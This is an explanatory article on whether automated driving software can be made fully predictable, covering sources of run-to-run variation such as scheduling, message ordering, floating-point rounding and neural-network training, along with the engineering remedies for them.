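# Can self-driving software be made fully predictable, and what counts as a bug?

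## The claim, and what "predictable" means for a driving system

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which a computer does the driver's work. Engineers call the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, with no human driver, an automated driving system (ADS). Makers design each ADS to drive only within an operational design domain, which is a stated set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions. A robotaxi built for city streets in dry weather is outside its domain on a motorway or in snow. Passengers have an interest in what the car will do next, and so do pedestrians and other drivers, who did not choose to encounter it. People often argue that its behaviour should be easy to predict, because a computer only executes its code.

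### The parts of a driving system

Apollo, an open-source ADS that the Chinese company Baidu develops with car manufacturers, has the usual layout. *Main Sources of Variability and Non-Determinism in AD Software* (Alcon, Brando and colleagues) describes its parts. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) deliver raw readings. Localisation combines satellite positioning, lidar and motion sensors to estimate where the car is. If someone steps off a kerb, perception detects her in the readings, classifies her as a pedestrian and estimates her heading and speed. Prediction estimates how she will move in the near future. Planning then works out a path for the car and a speed at each point along it, and control converts the path into steering, acceleration and braking commands. The cycle then repeats, and for safe driving it might last about a tenth of a second, according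 to *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2023).

Programmers wrote only part of this software by hand. Apollo uses neural networks for much of its perception and prediction, while its planning relies mainly on thresholds and hand-crafted rules. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with many constants, called weights. Training sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples.

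Apollo's design is modular, and each part passes the next a result that an engineer can inspect, such as a pedestrian's position and speed. An end-to-end model replaces most of these parts with one neural network, trained to turn sensor data into a driving path or command with few or no hand-written steps in between. Sifakis and Harel object that end-to-end systems lack explainability and that no rigorous technique exists for validating them. They also think driving is too complex for the older method, in which engineers model every function explicitly, and they recommend a hybrid approach.

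### The argument

Set out in steps, the common argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The software of an ADS is a fixed list of instructions.
2. A computer executes those instructions and nothing else, so the same input always gives the same output.
3. So the finished software already settles what the car will do in every situation.
4. The people who wrote the software meant the car to drive well.
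5. So if the car does something that surprises them, they made a mistake in writing it. Every surprise is a bug.

"Bug" here means a fault in the implementation that makes the system depart from its specification, the statement of what it has to do. In everyday use, people apply the word to almost anything a computer does that they dislike.

The defender can reasonably apply the first step to neural networks too, even though nobody wrote their weights. Training changes the weights, but once the manufacturer freezes them the network is a fixed function like any other, so on this version of the argument it makes no difference whether a person or a training procedure chose them. For example, a single artificial neuron might multiply the car's speed in metres per second by 1.5, subtract the gap to the obstacle in metres, and trigger the brakes if the result is positive. At 20 metres per second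 and a gap of 25 metres, the result is always 5. A real network combines a vast number of such sums but is just as fixed. Alcon and colleagues point out that a network in this state consists mainly of matrix multiplications (weighted sums in bulk), and that even the time these take is quite steady, although the timing of a whole ADS varies for other reasons.

The argument has a gap between step 3, which concerns what the software determines, and step 5, which concerns what its makers expected. To connect them, the defender needs a further premise, usually unstated, that people who fix a set of rules thereby know what follows from them, or could easily find out.

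### From the Analytical Engine to crash ethics

People usually trace the argument to Ada Lovelace. In 1843 she published *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*, her translation of Luigi Menabrea's article on the mechanical computer that Babbage planned but never completed, with long notes of her own. In the notes she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the machine, writing that it originates nothing and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". She also traced errors to the instructions, as in the modern argument. Even if the mechanism is unerring, she wrote, "the cards may give it wrong orders", referring to the punched cards that carried the program. She used astronomy to illustrate the engine's benefit. Of about 295 published coefficients for the moon's motion, only 101 agreed exactly between the astronomers who had calculated them, and 14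 differed in sign. She thought that slips in calculation ordinarily caused such discrepancies and that the engine would abolish them.

It is doubtful that Lovelace held the further premise. She stressed that the engine can solve a formula nobody has already worked out. One could even invent arbitrary laws for a series and use the engine to obtain numbers that nobody would otherwise have thought of obtaining, though she considered this little better than a philosophical amusement.

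Turing (1950), in the essay that proposed the imitation game as a test of machine intelligence, recast Lovelace's remark as the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He explained that he did not calculate enough, or calculated in a hurry, assumed that the voltage was the same in two places, and had forgotten the assumption by the time he ran the experiment. He attributed the opposite view to a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone, the assumption that a mind presented with a fact grasps all its consequences at once. Turing expected his critic to reply that such surprises reflect no credit on the machine. That may be a fair reply in a debate about whether machines think, but it has less force in a debate about cars, where the worry is that nobody foresaw what the vehicle did.

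Other passages of the same essay help the defender. Turing contrasts a digital computer with the universe as a whole, in which moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Computers jump between well-separated states, so small errors do not grow in this way, and reasonably accurate knowledge of the machine now gives reasonably accurate knowledge of it many steps later. Anyone with the table of its states and transitions can predict what it will do, or have a fast enough second computer predict it, though the Manchester computer of his day had about 2 to the power 165,000 possible states. Turing extends the first step of the argument to machines that learn, since the rules by which such a machine changes itself stay constant. But he adds that its teacher will often know very little of what is going on inside, while still being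 able "to some extent" to predict its behaviour.

Writers on the ethics of crashes rely on a related idea. Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, compares a driver who swerves for a deer with a programmer who has prepared the car for one. We excuse a driver's poor split-second reaction, but in Lin's view the programmer should make a better decision because they have time to think. The programmer does this with a cost function, an algorithm that assigns an expected cost to each available action and selects the action with the lowest. In one of his examples, a car on a cliff road meets a school bus partly in its lane. Thirty people are at risk, including the car's occupant. If a collision would kill each of them with a probability of one in three, the expected toll is ten deaths, against one if the car drives over the edge. Lin stipulates that nobody could have foreseen the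 bus, so the programmer can decide in advance how to weigh the outcomes, but their probabilities are available only when the event occurs.

So Lin's argument requires only that someone chose the rule deliberately, even if that person didn't know what it would do on any given road. He puts the moral point more harshly in a press article excerpted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, where he says a death that results from programmed behaviour "looks more like premeditated homicide". *Self-Driving Cars Will Teach Themselves to Save Lives*, also in the Center's collection, applies the charge of forethought to moral rules that people program in advance. It is less clear how far the charge applies to a car that learned to drive from examples.

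### Deterministic, repeatable, predictable, correct

The argument slides from "the same output" to "no surprises" and from there to "no mistakes". Four properties are in play.

A program is deterministic if the same starting state and the same inputs, including their timing, always give the same output. It is repeatable if engineers get the same result when they run the real system again on the same recorded data. It is predictable if a named person can say in advance what the system will do, using the time and money they have. It is correct if it meets its specification, so correctness is the only one of the four properties that depends on what people want from the car. Only predictability depends on a particular person's knowledge and resources, so the same car can be predictable to one person and not to another.

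A simple braking rule shows that software can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose an engineer writes a rule that brakes fully if the gap to the obstacle ahead is under 20 metres and otherwise holds speed. The specification requires the car to stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. The rule is deterministic. It is also repeatable, because running the same recorded list of gaps through it twice produces the same brake commands. Anyone who reads the rule can predict those commands.

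In this example, the car's brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, with no delay. A car travelling at speed *v* with deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. At 36 km/h (10 metres per second) this is 6.25 metres, so the car stops well short of the obstacle. At 72 km/h it is 25 metres, but the car has only 20, so it hits the obstacle at about 32 km/h. Following the rule produces this collision every time. The program has the first three properties and is incorrect at any speed above roughly 64 km/h. A wet road that halves the deceleration lowers the limit to about 46 km/h, which is one reason to specify speed and weather together in an operational design domain.

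The engineer may never have worked this out. If she had town traffic in mind when she chose 20 metres, the collision at 72 km/h followed from her rule from the day she wrote it, and she would have learnt of it from the crash. As in Turing's case of the unchecked voltage, nobody had predicted the behaviour, although it was deterministic and one line of arithmetic was enough to predict it.

Other versions of the rule combine these properties differently. If the program draws the braking threshold at random between 19 and 21 metres on each approach, it is no longer deterministic. Yet anyone can predict that at 36 km/h the car will stop between 12.75 and 14.75 metres short of the obstacle, and it meets the specification whatever number is drawn. If the threshold is instead 15 metres plus the next digit of π, the program is deterministic, since its state includes the place reached in π. But a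 passenger would feel the brakes come on at 18 metres, then at 16, 19, 16 and 20, and could not tell the sequence from chance. Turing also used π to show that one cannot normally tell from outside whether a machine contains a random element.

Turing also drew a distinction that applies to the crash at 72 km/h. An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave differently from how its designers intended. An error of conclusion can arise only once people attach a meaning to the output, as when a machine that is working correctly prints a false equation. Turing expected any machine that draws conclusions from past cases to make errors of conclusion now and then. A perception network is such a machine, because it labels objects based on its training examples.

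### Determinism belongs to a model

So far the braking rule exists only on paper, and Edward Lee, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguishes such a rule from the machine that runs it. In *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015), a paper about computers that control physical equipment, he calls a model deterministic if it has exactly one behaviour for given inputs. He argues that any definite statement about whether a system is deterministic, stable or safe is a statement about a model of the system. A computer program is a model in this sense because it describes behaviour that the hardware has to reproduce.

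Chips imitate an ideal discrete machine very well. Lee notes that they perform the same logical function billions of times a second, without a flaw, for years. But the imitation is imperfect, because a chip can overheat, lose power or have a bit flipped by an alpha particle striking its memory, and none of these events appears in the program. Turing had acknowledged that, strictly speaking, no machine moves by clean jumps from state to state. He called treating one as if it did a convenient fiction, like supposing that a light switch is always definitely on or definitely off.

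Lee (2021) also argues in *Determinism* that whether a model is deterministic depends on how one defines its inputs and behaviour, and that defining behaviour requires defining an observer. Suppose the braking program checks the gap ten times a second. A reading that arrives just after one check has to wait for the next, and at 72 km/h the car travels up to 2 metres in the meantime. If the input is only the list of gaps, two runs with the same list can end with the car in different places, so the program is not a deterministic model of the car. If the input also includes the arrival times, the model is deterministic, even though the vehicle is the same. The choice of observer matters too, because someone who records only that the brakes came on would not detect a difference in timing between the two runs.

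Lee does not oppose determinism. *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* concedes that the usual way of joining software to physical machinery loses the determinism that each has separately, but it presents two research projects, PRET for precise timing in software and Ptides for distributed systems, as proof that engineers can keep it if they design for it. According to *What Distributed Computing Got Wrong* (2026), a later book by Lee, circulating in draft, argues that nondeterminism comes from modelling choices and is not inevitable, even when many computations run at once. This helps the defender, but it means that the second step of the argument describes a design goal, which cars meet to varying degrees.

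### Predictable to whom

The definition of "predictable" names a person, and different people need different things from it.

A developer has the source code, the weights, the recordings from the road and as much computing time as the company will pay for. She wants exact answers about single events, such as why the car braked at a particular spot and whether the new version will do the same. A deterministic model is useful to her because, as Lee argues, it defines the one right behaviour for given inputs, and she can test the machine against it.

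An assessor, meaning a regulator or independent examiner who decides whether the vehicle may go on the road, needs a limit on what the vehicle will do that holds across the whole operational design domain, with evidence that does not rest on the developer's word. The assessor has little need to know what it will do at one junction on one afternoon. Alcon and colleagues report that deterministic execution is a goal of safety standards for cars and aircraft, as a step toward showing that such a limit holds, at least for timing. The assessor's needs can conflict with the developer's. The rule with the random threshold would irritate a developer trying to reproduce a fault, but could satisfy an assessor who asks only whether the car stops in time at 36 km/h.

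Passengers want to know where the car will stop and whether it will brake hard. They don't have the code or want to read it, so they learn most of this by riding in the car. They can't learn some things that way, such as whether the car would drive off a cliff to avoid hitting a bus. In Stanford CIS's *Automated cars and AI*, Lin advises making the ethical part of the programming transparent so that users and society know what to expect.

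A pedestrian at the kerb has a second or two to predict what a car will do, and only its movement to go by. Turing described a similar problem. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict a new one. Turing himself could have predicted it because he had the program. The pedestrian doesn't have the car's program, but she needs to know only whether the car will stop for her, not its path to the centimetre. A car that begins to brake at 16 metres one day and 20 the next makes that harder to judge, even if its developer could have listed every threshold in advance.

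## Why the same recording can run differently on the same computer

The second step of the common argument is that a computer given the same input always gives the same output. Engineers can test whether a complete driving system is repeatable by recording its sensor data on one drive and replaying it through the software many times.

### A thousand replays of one drive

Alcon and colleagues ran this test on Apollo. They used a simulator to record one 35-second drive, in which the car went straight, turned left, passed through two junctions and encountered about 20 other vehicles. They then replayed the recording 1,000 times, because the live simulator might have varied from run to run. All the replays ran on one desktop computer with an eight-core processor and a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Every replay began from the same system state, with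 no other application running.

Apollo's parts send each other data as messages. Alcon and colleagues counted the messages that three of these parts processed in each replay. Lidar segmentation picks out obstacles in the laser readings, and its output eventually feeds prediction and planning.

| Part of Apollo | Messages processed per replay | Most common count |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar segmentation | 512 to 535 | 530 (29.1% of replays) |
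| Prediction | 539 to 552 | 543 (22.8%) |
| Planning | 525 to 531, but 511 in one replay | 528 (39.0%) |

So the software did not do the same work each time. The planning run with 511 messages is the oddest, but its total computing time was ordinary, so an engineer who checked only running times would have missed it.

The experiment measured timing and lost messages. It did not check whether the car would have steered or braked differently, and a recording could not have shown the effects of a different command, because the recorded traffic does not react to the car. Many of the losses may have been harmless, since the planning software processed about 15 messages a second and would normally get a newer one within about 70 milliseconds of missing one. A car at 72 km/h travels about 1.3 metres in that time, which matters if the missing message was the first to show a pedestrian leaving the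 kerb.

### How a slightly late planner misses a message

Apollo stores messages in small buffers, and when a buffer is full, each new message replaces the oldest. In an example from Alcon and colleagues, the planner starts when it gets a new reading from the car's chassis. Apollo bundles that reading with the latest messages from localisation and prediction, and puts the bundle in a buffer that holds two bundles.

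The planner's first run is quick and uses the first bundle. The next two runs take a little longer, though still within the time the designers allowed, and bundles keep arriving at the usual rate. Just before the fourth run starts, the sixth bundle arrives and pushes the fourth out of the buffer, so the planner reads the fifth instead. The fourth bundle held the only copy of one message from prediction, so the planner never reads that message, even though nothing has crashed or missed a deadline.

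Something similar happened in one of the real replays. Lidar segmentation kept up with the sensor until message 105, then took unusually long to process message 106. By the time it finished message 107, message 110 had arrived. Its buffer held only one message, so 108 and 109 were lost. Segmentation lost no more messages in the stretch that Alcon and colleagues plotted, but it processed each one later than before, so the rest of the system worked with older information.

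### Scheduling and memory

An ADS runs as many threads, which are sequences of instructions that share the processor's cores. Interrupts and background services affect when the operating system switches between threads. Apollo typically runs on Linux, where engineers cannot realistically switch off every background service.

The threads also compete for memory. When a core needs a number, it first checks its cache, a small fast memory. If another task has displaced the number, the core has to fetch it again from slower memory. Alcon and colleagues use such interference to explain why running time did not rise with the amount of work. Their fastest lidar segmentation run processed 528 or 529 messages in 12.19 seconds of computing, less time than any of the 63 runs that processed fewer messages. They also cite randomness in the neural networks as a cause of the varying counts. This seems to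 conflict with their own description of Apollo, whose networks always give the same output for the same input, so scheduling and memory look like the better explanation.

Scheduling can also change a result directly. *Achieving Determinism in Adaptive AUTOSAR* (Menard, Goens and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example written for the Adaptive Platform, a software standard from AUTOSAR, a car-industry consortium. One program asks another to set a number, add to it and report the total. A programmer reading the code would expect the answer 3. But by default the platform gives each request its own thread, so the requests can run in any order, and the program prints one of four answers.

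### Messages in the wrong order

Autoware, another open-source ADS, uses Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2), a widely used package for passing messages between the components of a robot. A component publishes messages on a named topic, and any component that subscribes to the topic receives them. ROS 2 normally keeps messages in order within a topic, but it does not keep order between topics.

Bateni, Lohstroh and colleagues (2022), in *Xronos*, tested how changes in message order affect Autoware's planner, which learns the car's gear from one topic and its velocity from another. They had the vehicle interface publish four messages in sequence: the gear is "drive", the car is moving forwards, the gear is "reverse", the car is moving backwards. They ran each test 300,000 times. Sometimes the last two messages arrived out of order, so the planner received a backward velocity while its stored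 gear was still "drive".

Without any extra load, a check for this contradiction, in which the car appears to be rolling backwards in a forward gear, passed 99.8% of the time. If failures are independent, an engineer who runs the check 100 times has about an 82% chance of seeing no failures. When Bateni and colleagues flooded the system with messages, the error rate rose about a hundredfold. Developers who treat the contradiction as a fault will have tests that occasionally fail for no visible reason. But if they ignore it as a side effect of the message system, they can't detect when a car really is rolling backwards in a forward gear.

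### The order of additions

Even if two replays process the same messages in the same order, the arithmetic can differ. Computers store most measurements as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of significant digits, and round after each operation, so the way a sum is grouped can change its result. In double precision, which has about 16 digits, (10^16 - 10^16) + 1 is 1, but 10^16 + (-10^16 + 1) is 0. Neighbouring numbers of that size are 2 apart, so the computer rounds -10^16 + 1 to -10^16.

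Milder cases are common. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 study from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that adding the same eight numbers in many random orders gave 102 different totals. The true total was zero, and all 102 were within about 10^-16 of it.

Each artificial neuron in a neural network adds up many products, and a GPU may divide the sum between its cores. In one method, called an atomic add, each core adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes. The order of addition then depends on which cores finish first, so the rounding can change from run to run even with identical input.

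A threshold can turn such a tiny difference into a different action. Suppose a program scores the evidence for an obstacle, with 0.1 from the camera, 0.2 from radar and 0.3 from lidar, and brakes if the total is above 0.6. In exact arithmetic the total is 0.6, so the car does not brake. In double precision, the result depends on the order of addition: (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 and the car brakes, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6 and it does not.

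This happens only when there is a near tie. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a difference of 10^-16 changes about one decision in 10^16, which is too rare for any fleet operator to notice. But neural networks often run in shorter number formats to save time. In bfloat16, a popular 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 0.6 are about 0.004 apart, and a difference of one step would change roughly one decision in 250. The next sensor reading will usually break the tie a fraction of a second later, but the car will have moved by then.

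### Language models at temperature zero

Thinking Machines' main experiment concerns language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software normally draws one at random. At a setting called temperature zero, it always takes the most probable token, which should remove chance.

The researchers asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so a near tie between possible next tokens can change the rest of an answer.

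Thinking Machines found that a language model can answer the same request differently because the server processes requests from several users together, in a batch. The software divides up its sums differently for batches of different sizes, and the size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. People often blame atomic adds, but language models do not normally use them when producing text, and a GPU given the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times returned identical bits each time. The server is deterministic if one counts everybody's requests as its input, but an individual user still cannot repeat a result. This is an example of Lee's point that determinism depends on what one counts as an input.

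The researchers then rewrote the calculations to add the numbers in each sum in the same order at any batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the job took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with a first deterministic version and 42 after an improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports similar results from another team. In 50 trials, ordinary settings gave as many as 18 different outputs in one test, while the deterministic mode gave a single output in every test.

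A model running alone in a car has no other users, so this cause largely disappears. If the network receives the same number of camera images in every cycle, its batch size never changes. The batch size can vary if the software sends the network all detected objects as one batch, since a crowded junction then produces a larger batch than an empty road. A replay would still repeat the batch sizes exactly, unless a late message changed the list of objects, in which case the difference in timing would also cause a difference in rounding.

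Batching is a bigger problem in the developer's data centre, where engineers may replay many recordings at once. They may also use different chips from the car's. Thinking Machines note that the same multiplication may give a different value on another GPU or with another version of the software library, although each combination of GPU and library gives the same value every time. An engineer may therefore need the same type of chip and software as the car to reproduce exactly what it did.

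### Deliberate chance and flipped bits

Some driving software uses randomness on purpose. One kind of planner, the rapidly exploring random tree, picks random points in the space around the vehicle, tries to connect them to the paths it has found so far and keeps the connections that avoid obstacles. It may therefore plan slightly different paths around the same parked van on two runs. Generative models can also use randomness. A diffusion planner, for example, starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a path, so different noise can give a different path.

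Perception can also involve random sampling. Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.51 that an object is a cyclist and 0.49 that it is a pedestrian. Alcon and colleagues explain that Apollo always outputs the most probable class, in this case "cyclist", and ignores how close the other was. A program that chose the class at random in proportion to the probabilities would output "pedestrian" in nearly half of its runs. Alcon and colleagues consider it essential for safety to account for this uncertainty in some way, even if that makes the system's timing more variable. But a program can use the probabilities without sampling at random. For instance, it could slow the car whenever the top two are close, and it would do so on every replay.

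When developers want random draws, they can make them repeatable with a fixed seed. Computers usually generate "random" numbers with a formula, and the seed is its starting value. A toy generator might multiply the last number by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. From a seed of 7, it always gives 6, 1, 8, 11 and so on. Fixing the seed adds almost no work, but if several threads share the generator, the planner might get 6 and prediction 1 in one run, and the reverse in the next. To prevent this, developers must also fix the order of the draws or give each component its own generator.

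A fixed random seed does not prevent hardware faults such as a flipped bit in memory. The effect depends on which bit flips. Suppose the computer stores a gap of 25 metres in single precision, a 32-bit format. Flipping the least significant bit changes the gap by about two millionths of a metre. Flipping the lowest bit of the exponent, which sets the number's scale, halves the gap to 12.5 metres, so the simple rule that brakes at under 20 metres would stop the car before it needed to brake. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent makes the gap practically zero.

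Error-correcting memory protects against most of this. It stores extra check bits with each number, which typically let it repair one flipped bit and detect two. For faults inside the processor, manufacturers can add a second core that runs the same instructions in lockstep, and compare the results. If the results differ, something has gone wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which core is right, so the car still needs a safe response.

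### Fixing the order of execution

The remedies for scheduling and message order keep the speed of the hardware from changing the order of events in the program. One of them, logical execution time, has each task read its inputs at one set time and publish its result at another. A task that is allowed 25 milliseconds but finishes in 9 waits until all 25 have passed before publishing. Other tasks therefore see the same value at the same time regardless of how quickly the calculation finishes, provided it never takes more than 25 milliseconds. The drawback is that the system always waits for the worst-case time. Menard and colleagues report that AUTOSAR's older Classic Platform supports this method, but they consider it hard to apply to the more flexible Adaptive Platform, which AUTOSAR introduced for software with heavy computing demands.

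*Deterministic Coordination across Multiple Timelines*, by Lohstroh, Bateni and colleagues, describes the more flexible approach of Lingua Franca, a programming language for coordinating components. Every message carries a tag with a logical time, and each component handles messages in the order of their tags, whatever order they arrive in. If two messages for one component have the same tag, the program fixes which comes first. With this approach, Autoware's planner would always handle the change to reverse gear before the backward velocity that followed it.

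The receiver has to work out how long to wait, since a message with an earlier tag may still be on its way. Menard and colleagues calculate the wait from three limits: the sender's deadline *D*, the longest network delay *L*, and the largest difference between the two computers' clocks *E*. The receiver handles a message with tag *t* at time *t* + *D* + *L* + *E*. If *D* is 25 milliseconds, *L* is 5 and both components share one clock, so that *E* is zero, the wait is 30 milliseconds. As long as these limits hold, no message with an earlier tag can arrive after that.

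### A brake assistant before and after

Menard and colleagues tried this on a demonstration brake assistant from AUTOSAR. A camera sends a picture about every 50 milliseconds. A chain of components then finds the car's lane, detects vehicles in it, estimates their distance and determines whether to brake. Each component runs on its own 50-millisecond timer and reads from a one-item buffer.

Those timers cause trouble if they happen to leave too little time between one component writing its result and the next one reading it. Suppose the gap is normally one millisecond. If a result is two milliseconds late, the reader finds nothing new, and the following result arrives on time and overwrites the late one before it is read. With a gap of 25 milliseconds, the same delay would do no harm. The component that detects vehicles has a further problem because it needs both the picture and the lane,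 and it can combine one picture with the lane from a different one.

The researchers ran the unmodified program 20 times, with 100,000 pictures per run, and counted dropped and mismatched inputs. The error rate averaged 5.60% but ranged from 0.018% to 22.25%, even though the code and computers stayed the same. A team that tested the program only once could therefore have concluded that it was nearly perfect. The error rate seemed to depend mainly on the offsets between the timers, which depended on exactly when each component had started.

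Menard and colleagues then moved the same calculations into a deterministic framework based on tags, which required only a few code changes. They set deadlines of 5, 25, 25 and 5 milliseconds along the chain, allowed 5 milliseconds for each message, and report that the program then ran correctly and deterministically on the same boards. With these settings, the brake signal comes up to about 75 milliseconds after a picture arrives, and a car at 72 km/h travels 1.5 metres in that time. They acknowledge that waiting for the worst case adds delay, though the original components also waited, each for its next timer tick. The deadlines were estimates, and a production system would need an analysis of the longest possible running times.

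### How far repeatability can be bought

Rewriting a whole ADS this way would be a large job. Teper, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca*, built a tool that runs existing ROS 2 code under Lingua Franca without changing it. They tested it on a benchmark that imitates Autoware's 24 components, in 20 one-minute runs, and measured how much the order of two pieces of code drifted between runs. The drift reached 100% for some pairs under ordinary ROS 2 and was 0% for all pairs under Lingua Franca.

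The tool does not work for every program. Teper and colleagues exclude designs in which several components publish on one topic, because the receiver then has no fixed order in which to take their messages. They also exclude code that stops to wait for a reply, and systems whose structure changes while they run. Developers who use these features would have to redesign part of their software before using the tool.

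The published results come largely from Lingua Franca's developers, including Lee, and from demonstration systems and benchmarks, so error rates in production cars could be quite different. Bateni and colleagues describe the extra delay in their deterministic version of Autoware as manageable. In *Risk and Mitigation of Nondeterminism in Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bateni, Lohstroh and colleagues (2023) call its performance competitive for this application.

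Repeatability is easiest to get when engineers replay a recording in the laboratory, because they can stop the program's clock until every component has finished. Teper and colleagues describe an existing tool, RSLCPP, that does this for ROS 2. It runs all the components as a single process and blocks communication with everything else. With fixed random seeds, a fixed order of additions, and the same hardware and software versions, every replay should give the same result unless the hardware develops a fault. The main drawbacks are engineering work and slower computation.

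On the road, the software can't pause the clock, and a message may eventually arrive after its deadline. Designers must then choose between acting on time with incomplete data and waiting for consistent data. Bateni and colleagues suggest that an emergency brake should act on the data it has, whereas a car about to enter a junction might do better to wait. Their system supports both choices and lets programmers specify how the software responds to a late message.

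Even then, two drives along the same street will differ because the pictures arrive at slightly different moments. Menard and colleagues could not control the camera's timing, so their deterministic brake assistant stamps each picture with its arrival time, and only the processing after that point is exactly repeatable. A developer who has recorded the stamps can reproduce what the assistant did. Shortening the deadlines to make the car react sooner will make some messages late, but the program will report each one. The original assistant gave no warning, even in the run where more than a fifth of its inputs were missing or mismatched.

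## Why a repeatable program can still surprise its makers

If engineers remove every cause of variation, from late messages to flipped bits, the same recording will always produce the same steering and braking. They can then reproduce a recorded drive exactly, but they still don't know what the car will do on a future drive because they don't have its inputs yet.

### Inputs that do not recur

The most direct way to know a deterministic program's behaviour is to list its response to every input, but even a modest camera can produce too many different inputs to list. A colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels has 307,200 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. With 921,600 values per frame, there are 256 to the power 921,600 possible frames, or about 10^2,200,000. A million cars processing 30 frames a second for a century would process only about 10^17 frames. An exact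 frame practically never recurs, because sensor noise slightly changes the recorded values even when a parked car is facing a wall.

The figure overstates the problem, because almost all of those frames are meaningless speckle that a camera would never record on a road. But there are also too many realistic scenes to check. Suppose we could describe any scene with 20 features, such as the distance to the nearest pedestrian, the wetness of the road and the height of the sun, and each feature had ten possible values. That makes 10^20 scenes, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 3,000 years.

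A program can accept many different inputs and still be easy to predict if a short rule describes what it does. A program that brakes when the gap is under 20 metres accepts billions of different gaps, but an engineer can predict its response to each one from the rule, without a table listing them all. When a program has no such short description, an engineer has to test some inputs and assume that the program responds similarly to similar ones.

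### One frame late

That assumption fails near a threshold. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and its brakes slow it by 6 metres per second every second. It needs 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 34 metres ahead and the software detects him at once, the car stops about 0.7 metres short of him.

Now suppose the software detects him one frame, or 0.1 seconds, later. The car travels another 2 metres before braking, so only 32 metres remain. It hits him at √(20² - 2 × 6 × 32) = 4 metres per second, or about 14 km/h.

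A tiny difference in the picture can cause that delay. Suppose the car brakes once a network's score for "pedestrian" reaches 0.5, and a dark coat in front of a dark hedge scores 0.49 in the first frame and 0.51 in the second. If the hedge had been slightly paler, the first frame might have scored 0.50 and the car would have stopped. Either drive would replay perfectly, but predicting which one will happen would require knowing the brightness of the hedge and exactly how the network responds to it.

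Impact speed grows with the square root of the extra distance the car would have needed to stop, so a small shortfall raises it disproportionately. A car that needs 10 centimetres more than it has hits at about 1.1 metres per second. The first late frame adds 4 metres per second to the impact speed, the second 2.3 and the third 1.7.

Designers can keep the car away from the threshold by making it drive more slowly. At 18 metres per second, the car needs 27 metres to stop, which leaves 7 metres to spare, and it travels 1.8 metres per frame. The software could therefore detect the pedestrian three frames late and the car would still stop in time. A delay within that margin changes only where the car stops.

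### How training sets the weights

If the software had followed a hand-written rule, the engineer could have looked up how that rule treats dark coats. A neural network has weights instead of such rules, and training sets those weights through a long series of small corrections.

A model with a single weight, *w*, can illustrate the training procedure. It predicts the gap at which a human driver will start to brake by multiplying the speed by *w*, which starts at 1.5. In the first training example, a driver going at 20 metres per second began to brake at 40 metres. The model predicts 30 metres, 10 too few. The training program calculates how fast the squared error changes as *w* changes, which is 2 × (-10) × 20 = -400, and moves *w* a small step in the direction that reduces the error. With a step size of 0.0005, *w* rises by 0.2 to 1.7. The next driver was going at 10 metres per second and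 began to brake at 15 metres. The model predicts 17 metres, and the same calculation lowers *w* to 1.68. After many thousands of drivers, *w* settles near a value that is a compromise between them and that nobody chose.

With one weight, an engineer can still read the result as the rule "expect braking at about 1.7 seconds' distance". Large driving models have billions of weights, and a single one seldom means anything by itself. Engineers do choose the training data and the error that training reduces. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that most models learn mainly by imitating human or expert drivers. They point out that a recorded path is only what one driver did in one set of circumstances, and other paths may have been just as good. A model may also match the recordings through a shortcut, such as extrapolating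 the car's recent motion and largely ignoring the cameras.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Developers normally judge a network by its score on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training data but play no part in training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that networks with equally good held-out scores can behave very differently in real use. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return any of several such networks.

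A model with two weights shows how this can happen. It scores the evidence for a pedestrian as *a* × (human shape) + *b* × (zebra crossing), where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the car brakes if the score is above 0.5. In all the training pictures, people appear only on crossings and every crossing has someone on it, so any weights that add up to 1 fit the pictures. Each correction during training changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value. If *a* starts at 0.6 and *b* at -0.2, they end at 0.9 and 0.1. Swapping the starting values gives 0.1 and 0.9, and the car then fails to brake for a person who is not on a crossing.

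Two models whose training runs differed only in the random seed both get perfect scores on held-out pictures from the streets they were trained on. But when someone crosses where there are no crosswalk stripes, the first model outputs 0.9 and the car brakes, while the second outputs 0.1 and the car drives on.

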